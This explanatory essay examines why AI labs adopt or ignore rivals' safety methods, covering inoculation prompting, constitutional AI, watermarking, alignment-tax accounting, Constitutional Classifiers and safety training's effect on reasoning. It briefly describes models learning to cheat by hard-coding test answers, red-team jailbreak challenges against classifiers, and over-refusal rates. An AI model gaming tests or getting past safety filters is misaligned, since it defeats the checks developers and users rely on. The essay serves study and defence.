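# Why AI Labs Adopt or Ignore a Competitor's Safety Method

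## What it means for a lab to adopt a rival's safety method

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and China's DeepSeek. They sell competing products and publish some of their safety research. A safety method is a technique or working practice that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm. When one lab describes such a method, the others have to decide whether to use it. The lab that developed the method is the originator, and a competitor that uses it is the adopter.

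Inoculation prompting is a fairly typical example of a safety method that a rival lab has to decide whether to adopt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied it in a project under Anthropic's fellowship programme and put the paper and code online that October. Suppose a lab trains a model on coding solutions that cheat by hard-coding the expected test answers. The model learns to cheat. If the lab adds an explicit instruction to cheat to each training prompt, the model has less to learn from the bad examples, because they only follow the instruction, and it cheats less once the instruction is removed. This worked in four settings without much loss of the skills the training was meant to teach.

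Someone on a lab's training team reads the paper, which comes from a competitor's programme, and must decide whether to use the technique in the next model. Trying it takes little effort. But the experiments used supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and a lab will worry at least as much about cheating that a model learns on its own when it is trained with rewards. In the discussion under the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, a co-author later added that using the technique on clean data hurt the model's ability to follow instructions in one of two settings.

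### Where a method can enter a model

Labs build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on large amounts of it. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for its V3 model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers that are scored and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the scores reflect which answers people prefer. The lab then adds deployment safeguards around the finished model, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

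Labs can apply safety methods at different stages of a model's development. Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), describes filtering risky material before training, then using supervised examples and RLHF aimed at about 20 types of harm, then adding safety filters to the product. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) presents a method that changes pretraining by mixing synthetic text into the training data. The stage affects how soon a lab can adopt a method, because a change to pretraining has to wait for the next pretraining run, whereas a lab can put a new filter around a model it already sells.

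Some safety methods do not change the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) defines a system as aligned when it is trying to behave as its developer intends, and as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. It defines assurance as any evidence of either. Inoculation prompting aims to improve alignment. Watermarking generated pictures may prevent some harm without changing the model's aims, and an outside evaluator working at the lab provides assurance.

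### Four forms of adoption

A lab can adopt a rival's safety method by using the rival's technology under an agreement, reimplementing the method from a published description, using the idea under another name, or copying a working practice.

OpenAI has done the first of these with SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark. On 19 May 2026, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, OpenAI announced a partnership with Google to put SynthID into images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface. It added the watermark to supported audio on 31 July. OpenAI already attached signed metadata to its images under an industry standard, C2PA, but a screenshot removes the metadata, and a watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive. In October OpenAI said it was extending "this work" to text in the European Union to comply with the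 EU's AI Act, but the notice does not name SynthID.

A lab can adopt a rival's safety method without the rival's agreement if a paper describes the method in enough detail. The best-documented example is constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A developer writes a list of principles, the "constitution". A model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and a model's judgements then replace human ratings as the training signal. DeepSeek, citing Anthropic's paper, reports that it used "the constitutional AI approach" for V3 in areas where no program can check an answer. V3 voted on the quality of answers, and the votes served as feedback. On RewardBench, a test of how well a model judges answers, voting raised V3's average score from 87.0 to 89.6. DeepSeek reports that the whole method significantly improved results in "subjective evaluations", but does not claim there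 that it reduced harm. A lab may well, therefore, adopt a safety method for reasons that have little to do with safety.

Google adopted less of Anthropic's method. The Gemini report calls its procedure for generating training examples "loosely inspired" by constitutional AI. A model revised answers and chose between candidates, roughly as in Anthropic's method, but engineers used variants of Google's own content policies as the constitutions. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model intended for "sovereign" AI, also substitutes different principles. The model's developers deliberately avoided the commercial constitutions because a company can change its proprietary values, and used a publicly drafted set instead.

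It is harder to tell when a lab has adopted a rival's idea under another name. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, counts both the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution as AI constitutions, because both have final authority over other instructions and developers train them into the model. It excludes Meta's acceptable-use policy and xAI's system prompts. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) groups Anthropic's constitution with two OpenAI training techniques: deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason from a written policy before it answers, and a rule-based reward that penalises breaches of policy during RLHF. These similarities don't establish that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic, since any company with written content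 rules might think of training a model on them.

A lab can copy a rival's working practices without learning anything about how the rival trains its models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, independent testers with access like that of an employee. Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it a great idea and wrote "we will do the same", in a post reproduced in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. Frontier safety policies are an older example, in which a lab says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists what the policies share, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests, but notes that each policy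 remains distinct.

### What counts as evidence

Outsiders seldom see a lab adopt a rival's safety method, because most safety training happens in post-training, on data that labs keep to themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of that fall may have occurred because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. Training data and computing power were among the topics on which companies disclosed least, which is more telling than the fall in the average. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 developers, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

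A lab's silence about a method is weak evidence that it has not adopted it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, looked for documents that set out how each lab's models should behave. Its *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) records "no detailed specification available" for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers. Yet Google and DeepSeek had both already described using constitutions in training.

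Observers can also make the opposite error and mistake independent invention for copying. Two groups were working on inoculation prompting separately and found out about each other too late to merge the projects, so they agreed on a shared name and a joint release. If one group had been at a rival lab and published six months later, it would have seemed to be adopting the other's method.

The strongest evidence of adoption is a check that does not depend on the adopter's own account. SynthID in OpenAI's images comes close, because anyone can upload a picture to a public tool and see whether it carries the watermark. OpenAI runs the tool, however, and warns that a negative result is inconclusive because edits can remove the signals. A positive result still provides evidence from the picture itself.

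The next kind of evidence is a technical report that names the method, credits the source and describes the step. DeepSeek's account of V3 meets that standard and Google's account of Gemini nearly does. Both are the companies' own accounts, though it's hard to see why a lab would falsely credit a competitor. By contrast, Amazon says in its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that it borrows "learnings" presented by academic institutions at conferences, but it names no method, so nobody could check the claim.

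Outside tests can't always show whether a lab has adopted a rival's safety method, because they measure how a model behaves, and two quite different training methods can produce the same behaviour. This limit applies to the summer of 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models, which OpenAI (2025) describes as the first of its kind. An embedded evaluator might be able to see the training itself, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

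Pledges are weaker evidence of adoption. Altman's "we will do the same" is evidence of intention, but showing adoption would take a named evaluator with working access. A published policy can also require less than the practice it resembles. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five labs had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but judged that these have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

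Timing is the least reliable clue that one lab is following another. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the industry within hours of Amodei's second essay. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language report, notes that OpenAI had already published a framework for managing safety over a model's whole life on 18 November. It adds that Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer. On this account, it isn't obvious which lab was following the other.

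### The accounting condition

Whatever form adoption takes, a lab gains from it when

g + r > t + s + l + d

with all six terms in the same unit, say dollars over the life of one model, and all measured against not adopting.

| Symbol | Term | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| g | Private benefit | What the lab itself gains apart from reputation: a better product, fewer costly incidents, legal penalties avoided |
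| r | Reputational gain | Better standing with customers, staff, governments and the public |
| t | Alignment tax | The extra cost, in performance, money or time, of a system made safe compared with an equally capable one that was not |
| s | Switching cost | The one-off cost of replacing or altering a process that already works |
| l | Legal and licensing cost | Fees, negotiation and legal risk |
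| d | Lost business | Sales that go to rivals because they do not adopt |

The terms t and d are the easiest to confuse. If every rival adopted the same method on the same day, d would fall to zero but t would not change.

DeepSeek's better subjective evaluations belong to g, as does OpenAI's compliance with the AI Act when it marks text in Europe. *Alignment Pretraining* claims that developers are more likely to use a safety technique when it is simple to implement and reduces capability only slightly, that is, when s and t are low. This is plausible, but the paper assumes it while designing a method and gives no count of adoptions to support it. For d, one example is a lab loosening its own method. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic stopped committing to halt work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor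 had already released a similar one. Anthropic conceded that holding rigidly to its earlier approach risked leaving it behind.

No lab is known to have published all six figures for any method, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a method's benefits, in millions of dollars, are g = 10 and r = 2, and its costs are t = 4, s = 3, l = 1 and d = 2. The benefits total $12 million and the costs total $10 million, so the lab should adopt the method.

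Labs act on estimates, however, and not-invented-here bias, the tendency to rate an idea lower because it came from outside the group, works by shrinking the estimate of g. Write the estimate as kg, where k is 1 for an unbiased lab and smaller for a biased one. The lab now turns down a method that would have paid whenever

k < (t + s + l + d − r) / g

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.8. A team that discounts the rival's results by 30 per cent estimates benefits of 9 and costs of 10, so it rejects the method. If g were 40, the same team would still adopt it, so the bias should matter most for methods that are modestly worthwhile.

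The condition leaves out externalities, which are the costs and benefits of a lab's choice that fall on others. For example, someone who isn't fooled by a fake photograph because it carried a watermark has benefited from OpenAI's decision but pays OpenAI nothing for it. If e is the net effect on all outsiders, including the sales that rivals gain, then society as a whole gains when g + r + e exceeds the same four costs. A method with g = 3, r = 1, costs of 10 and e = 50 would leave the world 44 million dollars better off and the lab 6 million worse off, so a lab that considers only its own gains and costs will not adopt it.

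Labs may consider more than their own gains and losses. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though this is a chief executive's description of his own company. If he is right, Anthropic has acted as though some of e were its own. A lab that adopts a method at an apparent loss might also expect a larger r than outsiders can see, and either motive would lead to the same decision.

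## Alignment tax: what a safety method costs the lab that uses it

The idea of an alignment tax (t above) came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, with popularising the term. In a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", alignment removes all of its performance, so a developer must choose between an unaligned system and no system. They expect the real tax to fall between these extremes.

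Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping a group of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by finding less burdensome ways to align the algorithms labs already use. Reducing the tax probably matters more for whether a competitor copies a method, because the originator may have its own reasons to accept a high tax, and a rival that doesn't share them will mostly look at how high the tax is.

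### Performance, money and time

Jan Leike led OpenAI's safety team when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, and has since moved to Anthropic. He divides the tax into three kinds:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model.
- A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback.
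- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned well enough to release.

Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as the GPT-3 model it was built on. He thought most of this cost did not depend on the model's size. If so, the development tax becomes a smaller share of the budget as models get more expensive.

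Leike also proposed a way to measure lost performance. If an aligned model needs T per cent more computing power at inference (when it answers requests, as opposed to during training) to get back to its old score, the tax is T per cent. If the model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it does 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.3 times the work, so the tax is 30 per cent. (Leike's post gives 40 per cent, which counts all four answers as extra.) The measure is useful because a lab knows what computing power costs, but it fails when no number of extra attempts will bring the lost skill back.

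Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already made similar distinctions from the buyer's point of view. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later. Leike's performance tax makes a system less performance-competitive, the development tax less cost-competitive, and the time-to-deployment tax less date-competitive.

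The two lists don't match perfectly, however. Kokotajlo counts the cost of running a system as well as the cost of building it. Leike's development tax covers only building, so the only obvious place on his list for a filter that makes every answer more expensive is his measure of extra inference. The baselines also differ, since Leike compares a model with its own unaligned version and Kokotajlo compares it with other developers' models. A lab with a large lead can therefore have a substantial alignment tax and still have the most competitive product.

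The most damaging kind of alignment tax depends on what the labs are competing over. Kokotajlo imagines a race in which the first system past some level of ability improves so quickly that it gains a decisive advantage. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but 100 days late, loses that race. In a slower contest for ordinary customers, a 100-day delay might matter much less than a higher price. This is one reason a lab might accept an expensive filter but resist a voluntary delay in training, or the reverse.

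### How a small loss can decide a sale

Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant alignment taxes. A simple model of demand shows when this would be true. Suppose two labs, A and B, sell models at the same price, and buyers on average value the models at a and b points. Buyers also have tastes of their own, and σ measures how widely those tastes vary. A standard formula gives A's share of sales as

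share of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/σ))

If the models are equally good, each lab gets half the sales. If σ is 1, meaning that buyers mostly agree about which model is better, and A adopts a safety method that makes its model one point worse, A's share falls to about 27 per cent. If σ is 10, because buyers care about many other things, A's share falls only to 47.5 per cent. If A started 10 points ahead with σ at 1, it would still have more than 99.9 per cent of sales even after adopting the method.

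So a tax of 1 per cent can be trivial, but it is serious when models are nearly equal and buyers choose by the same measure, such as benchmark score or price per token. Leike's claim fits that case, but he argues from incentives and gives no sales data. Customers may also stay with a supplier because they have built software around its model, which would make σ larger.

### Constitutional Classifiers

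Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a safety method whose running costs are unusually well measured. They are filters that defend a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its safety training. The main worry is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a constitution, here a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden kinds, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model with no harmlessness training then writes questions in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and rephrase this synthetic data to add variety, and mix in ordinary harmless requests.

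The lab then uses the data to train two classifiers, which are themselves language models. The input classifier checks what the user has written, and the output classifier checks the answer as the main model produces it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. If a new danger appears, the lab can revise the list and generate new data without retraining the main model.

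Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the first prototype. About 183 took an active part, and in more than 3,000 estimated hours nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unsellable.

For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were guarding. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation needed for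 inference by 23.7 per cent.

The 0.38 figure comes from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic. The extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so a company that sells to chemists would get more complaints than it would expect from the average.

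Despite its cost, the system did not give complete protection. Anthropic put it online as a public challenge in February 2025, and within a week one of the 339 participants had found a universal jailbreak.

The development tax is harder to estimate. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first bounty programme and $55,000 for the public challenge, but these sums are probably small compared with the salaries. The paper on the next generation of the method has 29 authors, including Leike.

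### What changed in 2026

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that their classifiers "maintain deployment viability" despite their costs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that the same costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system, and they redesigned it in three steps.

The researchers first replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. The new classifier was harder to fool but cost 50 per cent more to run. They then added a cheap first-stage classifier that screened every exchange and sent only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage now used some extra computing power instead of annoying a customer.

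The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe. While a language model writes an answer, each layer produces numbers called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

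| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1 per cent overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. It reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the original system again, it refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, and against that figure the drop is about 32 per cent. The two intermediate designs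 refused fewer requests than the final one.

The saving in computing power is much larger than any of these differences and harder to dispute. The improvement in security looks real, but the numbers are small. The testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the 2025 design and one in the final system, and they made far fewer queries against the final system.

### The bill for a large lab

Consider an invented lab that spends $8 billion a year on inference and screens all of its traffic. At 23.7 per cent, the classifiers would cost it

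$8 billion × 0.237 = $1.896 billion

or about $1.9 billion a year. At 1 per cent, they would cost $80 million. A lab that turned the method down in 2025 might therefore sensibly adopt it in 2026, even if it cared no more about chemical weapons than before. In terms of the accounting condition, t has fallen by about $1.8 billion a year, and the benefits needed to justify adoption have fallen with it.

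Refusals add to the tax, though their effect is harder to estimate in money. If the lab handled a billion requests a day, a rise of 0.38 percentage points would mean 3.8 million more refusals daily. A rate of 0.05 per cent would mean 500,000. Some of these would be correct refusals of dangerous requests, so 500,000 is an upper limit on the number of harmless requests refused.

No competitor appears to have announced that it uses Constitutional Classifiers. The closest parallel is at OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI documents from 2025 that describe a fast first filter, which checks whether a conversation is about a high-risk topic such as biology, and a second filter that uses more compute and runs only if it is. The first stage of Anthropic's filter checks for jailbreak attempts instead of topics. OpenAI described its two-stage filter before Anthropic published its own, so this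 part of the design is not evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic. Both labs needed to reduce the compute their filters use, and they may have arrived at the two-stage design independently.

### What safety training does to reasoning

Unlike a filter, safety training changes the model itself and may make it worse at other things. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, measures this loss by comparing a model's reasoning score before safety training, J₀, with its score afterwards, J₁. The alignment tax is J₀ − J₁ if the score fell, and zero if it did not.

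Lin and colleagues found that RLHF made ordinary chatbots worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). A similar loss would matter more in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because customers choose them for difficult problems.

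In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning performance s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, lost through safety training. They trained it on 1,000 safety examples, using two different datasets, and tested it on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and broader mathematics problems (MATH500). Before safety training, its average score was 63.4 per cent, and it gave harmful answers to 60.4 per cent of dangerous test questions.

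The first dataset, DirectRefusal, taught the model to refuse after a short, fixed piece of reasoning. Harmful answers fell to 0.8 per cent, but the average reasoning score fell to 32.5 per cent, below that of the model s1.1-32B was made from. The second dataset, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning about safety. Training on it left the model with a higher reasoning score, 56.3 per cent, but more harmful answers, 30.8 per cent.

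Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable in the training process they studied. In that deliberately simple process, a lab finishes training a model to reason and then trains it on safety data alone. DeepSeek, in a passage they quote, describes a final stage for its R1 model that worked on harmlessness while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". A lab that trains for both at once may lose less of the model's reasoning ability.

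Researchers disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. The survey of trustworthiness defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises. The position in *EvalSafetyGap* seems better supported, because at least one method has made models much safer with very small losses elsewhere.

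That method comes from Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. Let the columns of a second matrix, K, be the inputs that reach the layer when the model works on general tasks such as mathematics and coding. Safety training changes the weights by some amount Δ. If ΔK = 0, then

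(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and the layer responds to those tasks exactly as it did before. Niu and colleagues therefore remove from each training update the part that would break this condition. What remains can still change how the model responds to dangerous requests. The protection is approximate in practice, because the researchers build K from 1,000 sample tasks and treat very small values as zero.

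The method was tested on two open chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 7.5 to 0.18 per cent for Llama and from 13.8 to 0.5 per cent for Qwen. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose slightly, from 75.4 to 76.4 for Llama and from 81.7 to 82.0 for Qwen. The largest loss was 2.9 points, for Llama on a test of following instructions. These were small models that do not reason at length, so the results don't directly answer Huang and colleagues. But they show that a performance tax can depend on how a lab trains for safety, not only on how safe it wants the model to be.

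### Whether the tax is the same for another lab

A lab that reads about a rival's safety method usually sees costs measured on the rival's own models. The same method can cost another model far more or far less:

| Safety training | Test | Model | Points lost | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeChain data | GPQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.0 | Huang and colleagues |
| SafeChain data | GPQA | s1.1-32B | 7.1 | Huang and colleagues |
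| SafeChain data | GPQA | LIMO-32B | 8.1 | Huang and colleagues |
| DPO-S | GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | Niu and colleagues |
| DPO-S | GSM8K | Llama3-8B | 12.9 | Niu and colleagues |
| W-DOOR | GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 23.8 | Niu and colleagues |
| W-DOOR | GSM8K | Llama3-8B | 4.3 | Niu and colleagues |

DPO-S trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is safer, and W-DOOR is another published safety technique. Qwen loses less mathematical ability with DPO-S than with W-DOOR, while the reverse is true for Llama. A lab that cared most about mathematics would therefore choose the wrong method if it relied on results for the other model.

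The SafeChain rows are in some ways more worrying, because all three models started from the same base and differed only in how their developers had taught them to reason. The safety benefits varied too. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. The SafeChain paper had reported that the method could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues, using a sample of the same data on other models, found that reasoning got worse.

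Huang and colleagues note that SafeChain's examples came from a closely related DeepSeek model, which may explain why the DeepSeek model lost so little. They suggest that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would have written itself.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model that averaged 57.8 per cent on four reasoning tests. Training on the original DirectRefusal data cut that score to 18.5. The researchers then had s1.1-7B reword the same safety examples, discarded failed attempts, and trained a fresh copy on the result. This copy scored 48.7 on reasoning, and its average safety score was 96.3 per cent, compared with 99.5 for the model trained on the original data. With another dataset, R1-ACT, rewording raised the reasoning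 score from 21.1 to 42.3 and left average safety unchanged. With a third, STAR-1, it changed the reasoning score by only 3.4 points.

This evidence comes from one small model, and rewording did not remove the tax. Still, it suggests that a lab adopting a competitor's method should copy the procedure but generate its own data, even when the competitor's data is free to download.

The overhead of Constitutional Classifiers is roughly the cost of the classifiers divided by the cost of the model they guard. Anthropic's figure of 1 per cent assumes a large model, Claude Opus 4.0. If another lab used equally expensive classifiers to guard a model that cost a fifth as much to run, the overhead would be about 5 per cent, or $400 million a year on an inference budget of $8 billion. It would also be higher if more of the lab's customers asked about chemistry or biology, since the probe would probably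 send more requests to the second stage. A lab can estimate both effects from its own prices and traffic before it commits to the method, but it has to train and test a model to find out how much a new kind of safety training will weaken the model's reasoning.

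## Commercial advantage: safety methods that also improve the product

Some safety methods make a model better at the work customers pay for. A method has a negative alignment tax if it makes the product better or cheaper overall. The forum post *The case for a negative alignment tax* urges researchers to look for such methods, arguing that companies will keep building more capable AI anyway and will readily adopt a technique that helps them do it. In the accounting condition, the private benefit g of such a method is larger than its alignment tax t. A lab might still reject the method if switching to it or licensing it cost too much.

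An alignment windfall is a similar idea measured in profit. It is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful future systems and to raise its profits within the next 3 to 12 months. A technique that makes a model more capable but takes three years to pay back is not a windfall, although its alignment tax may be negative. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers could be a windfall even if it slows the chatbot slightly.

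Several readers of the post objected to the idea of a negative tax. One pointed out that RLHF usually rewards a model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that a developer who told the raters to ignore harmlessness would probably lose no capability and might gain some. On this view, training for harmlessness still carries a tax, but the gains from training for helpfulness hide it. Another reader argued that a lab should compare spending on alignment with the best alternative use of the money.

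The objection about harmlessness matters for adoption when a lab can separate the part of a method that makes a model helpful from the part that makes it harmless. Suppose the first part is worth $10 million to a lab and the second costs it $2 million. The whole method is worth $8 million, so a lab that must take both parts or neither will adopt it. A lab that can separate them, and cares only about profit, will take only the part that makes the model helpful.

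### The origins of RLHF

RLHF is the usual example of a safety method that also improves the product. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from the difficulty of writing down a reward for reinforcement learning. It isn't obvious how to write one for a robot that should scramble an egg, and a robot trained on a crude formula may score well without doing what its designers wanted. The paper links this difficulty to the worry that AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from human values.

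Their solution was to have people compare examples of behaviour. The system had two neural networks, a policy that chose actions and a reward predictor that estimated how much a person would like the results. While the policy played an Atari game or moved a simulated robot, contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better one. The researchers trained the predictor to match these choices and trained the policy to get high scores from the predictor. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging new behaviour.

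If the predictor gives two clips total rewards of r₁ and r₂, the estimated chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

This is the market-share formula from the previous section with σ set to 1, so a one-point lead gives a probability of 73 per cent. Training adjusts the predictor to give high probabilities to the choices people made.

Asking a person to score every action would have taken far too much human time, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned predictor, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

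### InstructGPT

OpenAI brought the method to its commercial language models with InstructGPT, starting from GPT-3, a pretrained text predictor. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps of training:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts.
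2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Ranking saves labour, since nine ranked answers give 36 pairs to learn from.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning raised the scores that its answers got from the reward model.

In the reinforcement learning step, training maximises the average of

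r − β log(p/p₀) + γ log q

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the probability the model now gives to its answer, and p₀ is the probability the fine-tuned model gives to the same answer. The β term penalises the model for drifting from where it started, because it might otherwise produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. The γ term uses q, the probability the model gives to samples of its pretraining text, to keep the model good at predicting ordinary writing.

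OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT about 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when the researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the experiment roughly measured the quality of the product the company was selling.

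The same training made the model worse on several public benchmarks, including two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and reduced it with the γ term, which mixes pretraining text into the training. This improved the scores on all the affected benchmarks and hardly changed the contractors' preferences. The model then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on the reading tests and translation. Raising β instead lowered the reward more and never fully restored the reading scores.

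The remaining alignment tax mostly affected tasks that customers seldom requested. Classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent of their prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The method also required little extra computing. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. Leike's estimate of 5 to 20 per cent for the whole project is higher, presumably because it includes staff.

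### From OpenAI to its competitors

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, and credited techniques from the company's alignment research. Anthropic published a paper on its own RLHF training the same year. Anthropic reported that alignment training improved the abilities of large models but made smaller models, those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, less capable, in a passage quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. Google's 2023 report on Gemini also describes RLHF.

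The post also claims that all the leading labs have adopted RLHF to some degree, probably because they could not compete without it. This may well be true, but the post includes no survey of labs to support it.

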